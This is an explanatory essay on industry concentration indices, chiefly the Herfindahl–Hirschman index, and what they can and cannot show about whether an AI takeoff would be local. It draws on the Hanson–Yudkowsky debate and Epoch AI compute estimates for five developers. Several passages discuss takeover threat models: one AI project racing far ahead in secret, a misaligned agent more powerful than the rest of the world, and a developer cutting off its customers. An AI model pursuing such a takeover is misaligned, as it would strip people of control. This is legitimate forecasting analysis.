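# Concentration indices for frontier AI development and the question of a local takeoff

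## What concentration indices measure, and what makes an AI takeoff local

A concentration index is a number that summarises how far a few firms dominate an industry. Economists compute these indices from market shares, and antitrust agencies use them to help decide which mergers to examine more closely. The best known is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market. Shares are usually expressed as percentages, so the index runs from near 0 for an industry of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly.

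Economists now compute the same number for artificial intelligence. Most of the attention goes to frontier developers, the small group of organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build models at or near the highest capability available. Some of the interest is in prices and competition, as in any industry, and some comes from a debate about AI "takeoff", a period of rapid progress in what AI systems can do. A takeoff is local if one actor pulls far ahead of all others during it, and distributed, or global, if many actors advance more or less together. Whether a high HHI among frontier developers indicates that a local takeoff is more likely, and a low one that it is less likely, depends on what the index adds up and why economists came to rely on it.

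### Shares, squares and equivalent firms

A firm's market share is its part of some total, usually sales but sometimes units, users or productive capacity. The choice of that total, the denominator, determines which firms count as being in the market. A concentration ratio is the combined share of the largest firms. In a hypothetical industry of five firms with shares of 30, 20, 20, 20 and 10 percent, the ratio for the top two firms (CR2) is 50 percent and the ratio for the top four (CR4) is 90 percent. These ratios don't show how the top firms divide their combined share. For example, an industry split 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 also has a CR4 of 90 percent.

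The HHI distinguishes the two industries. It is 900 + 400 + 400 + 400 + 100 = 2,200 with the 30 percent leader and 3,600 + 400 = 4,000 with the 60 percent leader. Economists also write shares as fractions, which gives 0.22 and 0.40. In this form, the HHI is the average market share of the firm that receives a randomly chosen dollar of sales. In the industry with the 30 percent leader, that average is 22 percent.

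Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the numbers equivalent, which is how many equal-sized firms would produce the same index. For the invented industry it is 4.5, so its five unequal firms are about as concentrated as four and a half equal ones. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that computes the HHI for each layer of the AI supply chain, credits this reading to the economist M. A. Adelman, who published it in 1969. Akimitsu calculates an HHI of 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, essentially all of which is supplied by three firms. Three equal firms would have an HHI of 3,333, but these differ in size, so the numbers equivalent works out to about 2.4.

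The distance between 3,333 and 4,174 is an instance of a general identity. With n firms, and shares as fractions,

HHI = 1/n + n × (variance of the shares).

The average share is always 1/n. The sum of squared deviations from that average, Σ(sᵢ − 1/n)², expands to Σsᵢ² − 1/n. It is also n times the variance by definition, so Σsᵢ² = 1/n + n × variance. In the invented industry, the deviations are +0.1, 0, 0, 0 and −0.1, so the variance is 0.02/5 = 0.004 and the sum of squared shares is 1/5 + 5 × 0.004 = 0.22, as before.

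An industry can reach a given HHI by having few firms or by having unequal ones, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the index alone. The values below are calculated from hypothetical shares.

| Industry | Largest share | CR4 | HHI | Numbers equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 20, 20, 10 | 30% | 90% | 2,200 | 4.5 |
| Four firms with 25 each | 25% | 100% | 2,500 | 4.0 |
| One firm with 50, fifty firms with 1 each | 50% | 53% | 2,550 | 3.9 |

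An industry with a 50 percent leader and many tiny rivals has almost the same HHI as a four-way tie, though only the first has one actor out in front. The HHI does limit the leader's share, L. Since L² is one of the terms in the sum, L is at most the square root of the HHI, and since no firm's share exceeds L, L is at least the HHI. At an HHI of 0.22, the leader holds between 22 and 47 percent.

The HHI also doesn't depend on which firm holds which share. If the 30 percent firm and the 10 percent firm swap places, the sum is still 2,200. An industry whose leader changes every year can therefore have the same series of HHI values as an industry with the same leader for twenty years.

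### From trade dependence to steel

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the index in 1945 to study trade between countries, not firms. His book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* examined how states use trade to gain political influence. Akimitsu recounts Hirschman's argument that a large state can steer its trade toward smaller partners and then exploit the dependence this creates. A small country that sells most of its exports to one buyer has few alternatives if that buyer threatens to stop. To measure this dependence, Hirschman squared each partner's share of a country's trade, added up the squares and took the square root.

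Orris Herfindahl arrived at the sum of squares, without the square root, in his 1950 doctoral thesis on concentration in the American steel industry. Herfindahl's name stuck, though some economists credited the statistician Corrado Gini. In 1964 Hirschman pointed out in a short note in the *American Economic Review*, "The Paternity of an Index", that his 1945 book had come first. The name Herfindahl-Hirschman index is a compromise.

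The index began as a measure of something close to power. Hirschman computed it for the weaker country, the one that depended on others, and a high value meant that this country had few alternatives. Herfindahl's version describes a whole industry from outside. Antitrust economists now give a third reason for using the index, which concerns prices.

### How squared shares relate to prices

The standard justification uses a model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Several firms sell an identical product. Each decides how much to produce while taking the output of the others as given, and the price P falls as total output Q rises. Firm i produces qᵢ units at a constant marginal cost cᵢ, the cost of making one more unit, so its profit is

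P(Q) × qᵢ − cᵢ × qᵢ.

One more unit brings the firm the price P and costs it cᵢ. It also pushes the price down slightly, by the slope P′(Q), on every unit that the firm already sells. The firm expands until these effects cancel:

P + P′(Q) × qᵢ − cᵢ = 0.

Moving terms and dividing by P gives the firm's margin, the part of the price that exceeds marginal cost:

(P − cᵢ)/P = −P′(Q) × qᵢ/P.

Now multiply and divide the right-hand side by Q. The fraction qᵢ/Q is the firm's market share sᵢ. What remains, −P′(Q) × Q/P, is one over the price elasticity of demand ε, which is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by one percent. So

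(P − cᵢ)/P = sᵢ/ε.

Each firm's margin is its market share sᵢ divided by the elasticity ε. The industry's average margin, weighted by market share, is therefore Σ sᵢ × sᵢ/ε, which equals the HHI divided by ε.

In the invented industry, with an HHI of 0.22 and an elasticity of 2, the average margin is 0.22/2, or 11 percent. The leader's margin is 15 percent, each middle firm's is 10 percent and the smallest firm's is 5 percent. If the product sells for $1.00, the leader must be producing at 85 cents a unit and the smallest firm at 95 cents. In Cournot's model, the leader's lower costs explain both its size and its larger margin.

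The result gives regulators a reason to use squared shares rather than the top four shares or some other summary. But it depends on Cournot's assumptions that products are identical, firms compete by choosing quantities, and nobody invents anything. If two firms with equal costs instead compete by undercutting each other's price, they drive the price down to cost even though the HHI is 5,000.

### Where the merger agencies draw the line

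Regulators use the index to screen mergers. When firms with shares a and b merge, the HHI rises by (a + b)² − a² − b², which is 2ab. If the 10 percent firm in the invented industry joins one of the 20 percent firms, the rise is 2 × 10 × 20 = 400 points. The shares are then 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, and the HHI is 2,600. The Department of Justice, which reviews American mergers along with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), uses the same four shares to illustrate the index.

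The two agencies' 2010 merger guidelines classed a market as moderately concentrated between 1,500 and 2,500 points and highly concentrated above 2,500. In December 2023 the agencies lowered those thresholds to 1,000 and 1,800. Under the 2010 rule, they presumed a merger was harmful if it left the HHI above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200 points, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024). The 2023 rule requires only an HHI above 1,800 and a rise of more than 100. The agencies also added a presumption against any merger that creates a firm with more than 30 percent of the market and raises the HHI by more than 100. Under the new thresholds, the invented industry, at 2,200, went from moderately to highly concentrated with no change in its firms' market shares.

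The lower thresholds adopted in 2023 were a return to earlier practice. The guidelines of the 1990s had bands divided at 1,000 and 1,800. In section *1.5 Concentration and Market Shares*, the agencies cautioned that these numerical divisions "suggest greater precision than is possible" with the available economic tools, and that cases just above and just below a threshold raise comparable issues, other things being equal. The agencies justified the 2023 return by citing experience and evidence from the years since 2010. Critics reply that the agencies did not say what the evidence was, and that studies of past mergers are too imprecise to favour 1,800 over 2,500.

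The 2023 version still appears to be in force. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) recalls speculation that the Trump administration would rescind it, some of it from Melissa Holyoak, a Republican-appointed FTC commissioner. That speculation mostly ended in February 2025, when the FTC's chairman told staff in a memorandum, *Merger Guidelines* (Ferguson, 2025), that the 2023 guidelines "are in effect" and would remain the FTC's framework until the agencies adopt a revision. He added that guidelines that change with every administration are of little use to businesses or courts. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still relies on them for the current rule on mergers with failing firms. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) covers the same quarter and reports new procedures for merger investigations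 but no new guidelines.

Judges can disagree with the agencies, and the recent record is mixed. The law firm WSGR explains that the FTC relied on the 2023 presumption when it challenged the purchase of the adhesives brand Liquid Nails by Henkel, the German maker of the rival brand Loctite. The FTC won a permanent injunction in August 2026. In November 2025 it had lost a case against the private equity firm GTCR over its plan to buy the company Surmodics. In *GTCR/Surmodics Win on Divestiture, Share Analysis and Captive Capacity*, the law firm Baker Botts writes that one lesson of that ruling is that merging companies can overturn the presumption by showing that revenue shares, and the HHI computed from them, misrepresent present or future competition. This limitation is serious where technology is changing quickly, because past revenue may be a poor guide to who will have the better product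 next year.

### Why economists distrust the inference

A high HHI is often taken to show that firms have market power, meaning the ability to hold prices above cost. The older structure-conduct-performance approach to industrial economics built a research programme on that inference. It held that an industry's structure determines how its firms behave, and that their behaviour determines how well the industry serves buyers. In 2019, Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton warned against reviving this approach. In Akimitsu's summary, they regard the inference from concentration to market power as discredited and insist on studying each industry on its own terms. Chad Syverson stressed the same year that conclusions depend on how market power is defined and measured, and that estimates of markups from company accounts rest on strong assumptions.

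Carl Shapiro objects that concentration may rise because rivals have merged and competition has weakened, or because an efficient firm is winning customers. Suppose the leader in the invented industry finds a better process and its unit cost falls from 85 to 76 cents, while the other costs and the elasticity stay the same. Solving Cournot's model again gives a price 2 percent lower, at 98 cents instead of $1.00, while the leader's share rises from 30 to 45 percent and the HHI from 2,200 to about 2,850. A merger can raise the index by the same amount and also raise the price, so a change in the index is of little use to someone who does not know its cause.

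Shapiro also objected that a national or broadly drawn figure need not correspond to any market in which firms really compete. Evidence from the United States supports this. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that concentration in product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. Lanier Benkard and colleagues, using narrow markets like those an antitrust court would recognise, found that the median HHI declined between 1994 and 2019. Both findings contradict the common view that concentration has risen steadily, and in both the difference comes from how the market is defined.

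Akimitsu replies that the boundary question is already settled for the steps of the AI supply chain, because buyers cannot substitute around them. This is convincing for the machines that print the most advanced chips, which come from a single company, so the HHI is 10,000 on any sensible definition of the market. It is also convincing for advanced chip packaging, where one firm does close to 90 percent of the work and the HHI is 8,100, little more than the square of that share. It is much less convincing for AI models, because customers can switch between developers' models or use several at once, which economists call multi-homing. Many can also run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download. Whether such models belong in the same market as the best proprietary ones is a matter of judgement, and the HHI depends on that judgement.

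### What "local" means

The idea of a local takeoff goes back to an exchange in late 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky held that once an AI system becomes good enough at improving AI systems, each improvement speeds up the next. A project that reached this point a little ahead of the others might go from unremarkable to overwhelmingly capable in weeks or less, too fast for anyone to copy it. Hanson expected progress to spread across the economy, as it has in most industries, few of which end up with one dominant firm.

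Much of the disagreement was about where improvements come from. If they come from a few deep insights, a single team can hold all of them and grow on its own resources. If they come from a great many tools, data sets and small techniques, as Hanson assumed, each project depends on what others have made, and a team that refuses to trade falls behind those that do. There is still a leader at any given moment, but it loses its advantage before that advantage can compound very far.

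How fast an AI takeoff is and how local it is are separate questions, although people often conflate them. AI could improve very quickly in ten companies at once, or a single government programme could slowly pull ahead of everyone over a decade. The AI researcher Richard Ngo came to prefer the question of locality for roughly this reason. The forum post *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* quotes his spectrum, which runs from a concentrated takeoff, inside one organisation in one country, to a distributed one that involves many organisations and countries. Countries matter as well as companies, because five developers under one government would look distributed to an antitrust lawyer but fairly concentrated to a foreign ministry.

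The post itself objects that "concentrated" is too vague to support the argument, and it distinguishes three kinds of concentration. A few organisations might dominate the development of the best models, which one could measure by their shares of computing power, revenue or research breakthroughs. A few companies might provide most AI services, or developers might license their models to many hosts. A few people might control what AI systems do, or billions of users might each direct their own. The post argues that these can vary independently and that the fear of a single misaligned AI agent more powerful than the rest of the world depends mainly on the concentration of control.

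A commenter disputed the independence, arguing that whoever has the hardware and the models can cut everyone else off, and in a takeoff probably would, so users keep control only as long as the developers permit it. The post's author replied that Amazon could in principle seize the servers it rents out, but it depends on its customers' payments and is bound by contracts and law.

The central question in this exchange is whether a developer in a takeoff would still need its customers. Amazon needs them because renting out its million servers is the best use it has for them. A developer whose own AI systems were speeding up its research might earn more by keeping its computing capacity to itself, which would weaken the commercial restraint just when it mattered most. Legal restraints might hold for longer if a government was able and willing to enforce them against a company with capabilities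 the government lacked.

In Cournot's model, the HHI is related to market power through the average price margin, so if the model fits, the index indicates roughly how much more than cost buyers pay. But the actor in a local takeoff might not be selling anything. A developer could keep its strongest model for internal use and move ahead while every share of revenue, users or usage stayed the same.

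The index also doesn't measure a developer's lead, meaning a difference in capability or the time a rival needs to close it, because it is calculated only from market shares. Two developers that match each other month by month and split the market evenly give an HHI of 5,000, far above the agencies' line for high concentration, even though neither is ahead. With ten developers that have equal sales, the HHI is 1,000, but one of them could still be two years ahead in its laboratory. The HHI can also stay flat while the leading developer changes three times in a year, which is evidence that leads are short.

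Hirschman's original use is closer to the takeoff debate, since it concerned who depends on whom and what the stronger party can extract. Applying it to AI would mean asking how much a customer, company or country depends on a particular developer, and what alternatives it would have if that developer withdrew.

The HHI can also be applied to inputs, especially computing power, where a share has a fairly direct physical meaning. If capability rises steadily with computing power, a developer with 25 percent of the total would struggle to pull far ahead of three others with equal shares. But if one insight can multiply the capability gained from every chip, as Yudkowsky supposed, equal shares are much less reassuring, because the first developer to have the insight would gain that advantage.

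## Robin Hanson's argument that industries rarely end up with one dominant firm

Hanson thought that insights powerful enough to put one developer far ahead were rare, and he drew much of his evidence from the history of firms and inventions. He saw no reason to expect a small AI project to be an exception. His argument was the first to use industry concentration as evidence about takeoff, though he relied on historical comparisons rather than market-share data.

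### A toolmaker that plans to take over the world

Hanson opened the 2008 exchange, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), with an imaginary company called UberTool that has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and uses each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

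The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience of computer professionals the first mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights to be effective, and these usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

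One team's failure is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky explained it differently. He thought Engelbart's team had too little "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work.

Hanson also listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor outperforms the rest. The gap grows if competitors start with unequal resources, if past wins make the next win easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks if information leaks, if competitors share standards or buy inputs from each other, or if there are enough niches for several to survive. Antitrust enforcement can also shrink it. An HHI measures the result of these factors, so Hanson's list is more useful for predicting how the index will change.

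Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, which fits his argument poorly. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, which he thought was mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky counted two takeovers, the first self-copying molecules and the arrival of human brains, and thought AI resembled these more than it resembled farming.

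### How many insights a takeover would need

Hanson estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10 percent. Their odds therefore differed by a factor of more than 11, a large disagreement but one that evidence could resolve.

Near the end of the exchange, Hanson concluded that the main disagreement was about locality. He distinguished an AI system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small modular ones. If AI systems improve mainly by accumulating content, and developers share standards and compete for customers, the whole sector could grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. To get far ahead, a project would need a long series of architectural insights that nobody else had.

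Hanson imagined twenty such insights, each doubling the system's effectiveness. Together they multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough. To take over the world, a system would need roughly the capacity of the world's population, which he put at ten orders of magnitude above one person's. Starting from one person's capacity, that works out to about 33 doublings.

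The project must also keep rivals from copying its improvements. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals reproduce each doubling by the time the leader has found three more. The leader is then at most eight times (2³) as effective as its rivals, no matter how many doublings follow.

Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is mostly architecture, and architecture is mostly deep insights. He thought that fixing the visible flaws in how people do science would speed up the thinking involved at least a thousandfold, or about ten doublings. Hanson answered that noticing that a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't tell you how to make a car.

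### Evidence on the size of innovations

When Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* revived the idea of a single runaway project in 2014, Hanson raised the same objection. He argued that better software may well make it easier to write better software, but that this feedback also helps everyone outside the project. To gain a lead, the project would have to benefit much more than everyone else.

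Hanson gave fifteen reasons for doubting this in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) posted as *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Several concern AI research. He wrote that in sixty years, high-level architecture had mattered only modestly for performance, new proposals for it were increasingly rare, and progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. A commenter complained that the evidence in the citations was much weaker than the text suggested, and Muehlhauser agreed.

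Hanson described his data more fully in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that the few most-cited academic papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations, and that this pattern looks the same in every field. He also pointed to the record of the best locomotive in service at any time since about 1800, in which the largest jumps make up only a small part of the total improvement. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, was a lump, but thought it was in line with the lumps of the previous seventy years. He said examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system could change his mind, especially evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains.

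Data on locomotives is better evidence than citation counts, which measure how often researchers refer to an idea rather than how much it improves anything. Neither measure rules out a sudden advantage, because steady improvement can get one developer past a capability threshold before its rivals.

Language models have since provided evidence for both Hanson and Yudkowsky. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) cites research in which model performance improves along a power law as data, computing power and model size increase. Such smooth improvement fits Hanson's view. But during the debate he was enthusiastic about Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering facts about the world into a database by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which later scored their predictions, lists Yudkowsky's low opinion of Cyc among the judgments that few readers would now dispute.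 Content turned out to matter a great deal, but developers got it into their systems with a general learning method rather than by entering one fact at a time.

### Is AI one more product in one more industry?

Yudkowsky objected that the historical record came from a world in which people did all the thinking. Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, depends on human engineers, so he argued that nobody should extend it unchanged to a world in which the engineers think a million times faster. The same objection applies to industries. A better lawnmower doesn't help its maker design the next one, but Yudkowsky expected that an AI system would eventually be able to improve everything that went into making it. On this view, general intelligence is an input to every industry, and the frequency of monopoly among ordinary products is a poor guide to AI.

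*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* similarly argues that economic trends are useless for predicting what happens after a 100-megaton bomb explodes, and that they become useful only if reasoning about the mechanism already gives an answer close to the trend.

The objection seriously weakens the base rate but does not defeat it. Yudkowsky said his method supported only loose, qualitative conclusions. The example of faster engineers concerns only speed, and every project that had them would speed up. To argue for a local takeoff, he also needed his claims about architecture and a reason why rivals would not learn what the leader knew. Hanson's list of causes also survives, because one can ask directly whether information leaks between AI developers and whether they depend on each other's products.

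The two men discussed secrecy only briefly. Yudkowsky said his argument would hold even if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is not unheard of.

Hanson estimated a chance of between 1/4 and 1/2 that the long series of growth spurts (animal brains, humans, farming, industry) would not continue roughly as before. That series is about growth rates, not monopoly, but suppose that a local takeoff could happen only if it broke. An overall probability below 1 percent would then require the chance of a local takeoff after a break to be below 4 percent if the chance of a break is 1/4, or below 2 percent if it is 1/2. Yudkowsky's 10 percent would require 40 or 20 percent. On this reading, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed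 about what would happen after such a break, which a count of past monopolies can't settle.

### Marx's giant firms and Drexler's services

*How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) compared the fear of a single dominant AI to an older forecast. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry, and the monopolists to merge into a few giant firms that ran everything. Hanson wrote that most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become so large, because of what they know about how firms choose to "make or buy" what they need. A firm tends to make for itself whatever needs close coordination with its main business or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise it is usually more efficient to stay small and buy from others.

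Hanson was responding to *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report by the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler's argument is about the size of tasks, rather than the size of innovations, which was the subject of Hanson's earlier argument. Drexler describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, such as translating, planning, testing software or monitoring other systems, many of which separate firms could supply. He treats improving AI as another service, separate from the ones it improves, so progress could be fast without any single system rewriting itself. Each service has a narrow task and so has little reason to take over the world to complete it. A developer might lead in one service and still have to buy the others.

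Hanson reported several objections. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that systems trained as a whole had beaten systems assembled from hand-designed parts, first in computer vision and then in language. He expected separate services to arrive first, because they need less computing power, and a unified agent to outperform them later at most tasks. Another critic thought that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and that merging services that need similar abilities would be more efficient. Peter McCluskey, a blogger whom Drexler had mildly persuaded, considered an AI project to cure cancer. People would have to check each of its smaller goals, which might delay the cure by hours or months. He had not found a realistic case in which the delay created a strong incentive to use a unified agent, but this one came close enough to unsettle him.

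Hanson answered that these are claims about economies of scale, and that similar claims had led people to overestimate how large firms would become. The comparison fairly puts the burden of proof on his critics, but it doesn't measure the economies of scale in AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite 2025 studies in which groups of cooperating language-model agents often failed to beat a single strong agent. These results support Shah only partly, because the single agent performs best when it can use search engines and other outside tools, which another firm can supply.

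### Whether industries do stay competitive

Hanson's premise needs checking against American industry, where national concentration has mostly risen. Akimitsu cites Gustavo Grullon and colleagues, who found that more than three-quarters of American industries became more concentrated after the late 1990s. Jan De Loecker and colleagues estimated that the average markup rose from 21 percent over marginal cost in 1980 to 61 percent. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the CR4 has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points across the private sector since the late 1990s. In retail it rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent.

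The trend is in the direction Marx predicted, but these figures are far from his conclusion. With a CR4 of 40 percent, the HHI can't exceed 1,600, and it approaches that value only if one firm holds almost the whole 40 percent and all the others are tiny. Even 1,600 is below the agencies' 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market.

National concentration can also rise while buyers gain choices. If ten towns of equal size each have one independent shop, every town has an HHI of 10,000 and the national HHI is 1,000. If a chain then opens a branch in each town and wins half the customers, the local HHI falls to 5,000 while the national HHI rises to 2,750. Similar expansion may explain the finding by Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues that national concentration rose while local concentration fell. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite work by Dominic Smith and Sergio Ocampo that attributes most of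 the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 to chains expanding into new areas. The decline that Benkard and colleagues found in narrow product markets also supports Hanson, because firms in those markets compete for the same customers.

Other evidence fits Hanson's argument less well. Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann have traced a century of rising concentration among American corporations, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite their finding that this rise coincides with higher spending on research and information technology. Frontier AI development involves heavy spending on both, so the right comparison may be with research-heavy industries, not the whole economy. The AI supply chain already contains a monopoly in the machines that print advanced chips, though that monopolist has not taken over the other steps.

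### Could AI itself make firms larger?

Hanson has continued to treat the slow growth of firms as evidence. On a podcast with the commentator Richard Hanania, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), he argued that firms are already a kind of superintelligence and that they improve only slowly. He has also written that a runaway AI would have to be "extremely capable at managing its now-enormous internal coordination problems", as quoted in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a forum post critical of him. But if coordination costs keep firms small, a technology that reduces those costs could make the history of firms a poor guide.

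Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model this possibility. They start from an argument that the economist Friedrich Hayek made in 1945 against central planning. Much useful knowledge is local and hard to put into words, so the people who have it should make the decisions. In the simplest version of the model there are two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés, and a headquarters. Either headquarters or the managers own the cafés, and everyone then decides how much effort to invest. Two quantities matter:

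- λ, at least 1, is the factor by which joint direction of both cafés multiplies the value of extra effort.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that value, measured without the gain from joint direction, that a manager could obtain alone.

The parties divide the proceeds according to what each adds, averaged over every order in which they might join. Under central ownership, joint direction contributes λ/6 to a manager's incentive to invest. Under local ownership, the corresponding terms are 1/6 for working with headquarters and α/2 for the manager's ability to walk away and run the café alone. The remaining term is the same in both cases. The managers therefore invest more under central ownership if

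λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always invests more when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more efficient. If a manager could obtain a fifth of the value alone, λ must exceed 1.6.

Hayek's point enters when only the manager can hold the local knowledge. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning a café whose manager has left, and local ownership is better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI removes this obstacle by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can own. AI also lets headquarters process more information. With N managers and enough capacity to coordinate K of them, the condition becomes

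λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 managers and an α of 0.2, λ must exceed about 12 if headquarters can handle ten cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all 100 (calculated).

The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. The early evidence for it comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s, for example, the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to bake and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that such trends don't necessarily predict what more powerful AI will do. They also expect some decisions to stay local because certain knowledge is hard to write down, distant controllers can react too slowly, or the law requires a person to decide.

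This undermines Hanson's use of firm size more than his argument about innovation. A firm might absorb cafés, warehouses and suppliers without discovering anything its competitors can't copy, and an economy of a few hundred much larger firms would still not have one actor far ahead of the rest. The model matters most to whether a takeoff would be local if a frontier developer could use its own AI to do in-house what it now buys, since dependence on suppliers was one thing Hanson expected to hold a leader back. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that decentralized decision-making may work better in periods of turbulence and innovation, and a takeoff would be an extreme example of both.

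## Computing power used by five frontier developers

Hanson's evidence came from industries in general. Researchers can now estimate frontier AI developers' shares of one input, computing power (compute). Developers need compute to run experiments, train models and run the finished models for customers, which is called inference. Compute is harder to hide than a model because a data centre needs land, chips and a great deal of electricity.

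In September 2026, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI development, published estimates of the compute that five developers use, whoever owns the chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's frontier AI division) and SpaceXAI, which was called xAI until SpaceX bought it.

The unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

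### From gigawatts to chips

None of the five publishes a full list of its chips, so the researchers estimated each company's computing power from other figures. OpenAI is the easiest case because it has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres could draw at the end of 2023 (0.2 gigawatts), 2024 (0.6 gigawatts) and 2025 (1.9 gigawatts).

The amount of compute a gigawatt can power depends on the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 draws about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so one megawatt runs about 690 H100s. The GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s is equivalent to about 1,210 H100s (both per-megawatt figures are calculated). OpenAI doesn't say which chips it rents, so the researchers assume that its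 additions each year match the mix of chips Nvidia sold, with a lag of half a quarter to two quarters for installation.

The disclosed gigawatts probably refer to computing equipment alone, but the researchers allow a 10 percent chance that they include cooling and other overheads, in which case the true figure is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. They combine this with the other uncertainties in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total. For OpenAI in December 2025, the median, or middle result, is 1.743 million H100e. The 90 percent interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of results, runs from 1.251 to 2.185 million.

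The result is also close to an estimate based on spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and dividing that by likely rental prices gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

The estimate for Anthropic rests on weaker evidence. Its main input, 1.4 gigawatts of power, comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI has an interest in how its rival looks. Roughly half of that power probably goes to Trainium2, an Amazon chip that gives about 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia and Google chips that give about 977. At the average of 865, 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e. Spending suggests a lower number, since Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, while the memo implies it had almost three-quarters of OpenAI's power. The gap may exist because Anthropic added much of its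 capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. An Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and Anthropic rented a good deal elsewhere, so a total near a million is plausible.

It is unclear how much of Google's and Meta's computing power goes to their frontier labs. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which roughly 3.4 million were running. Its chief financial officer said that about half of this kind of compute served its cloud business. The researchers guess that DeepMind used 35 percent of the cloud half (mostly to run its Gemini models for businesses) and 57 percent of the other half, which makes 46 percent overall, or 1.58 million H100e. For Meta, they assume that just over half went to the frontier lab and the rest mainly to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. They call their range for Meta "pretty rough".

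SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX described its data centres in documents for its stock market listing. Its two large sites in Memphis held about 554,000 H100e and other sites about 61,000, matching the September announcement's total of 615,000. The documentation's estimate is 635,000 because it includes a one-in-three chance that another block of chips was already running.

### The index for the five

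The shares and their squares below are calculated from the published medians.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval (millions) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.251–2.185 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.008–2.549 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.842–1.717 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.606–1.638 | 16.3% | 264 |
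| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.551–0.700 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | 100% | 2,219 |

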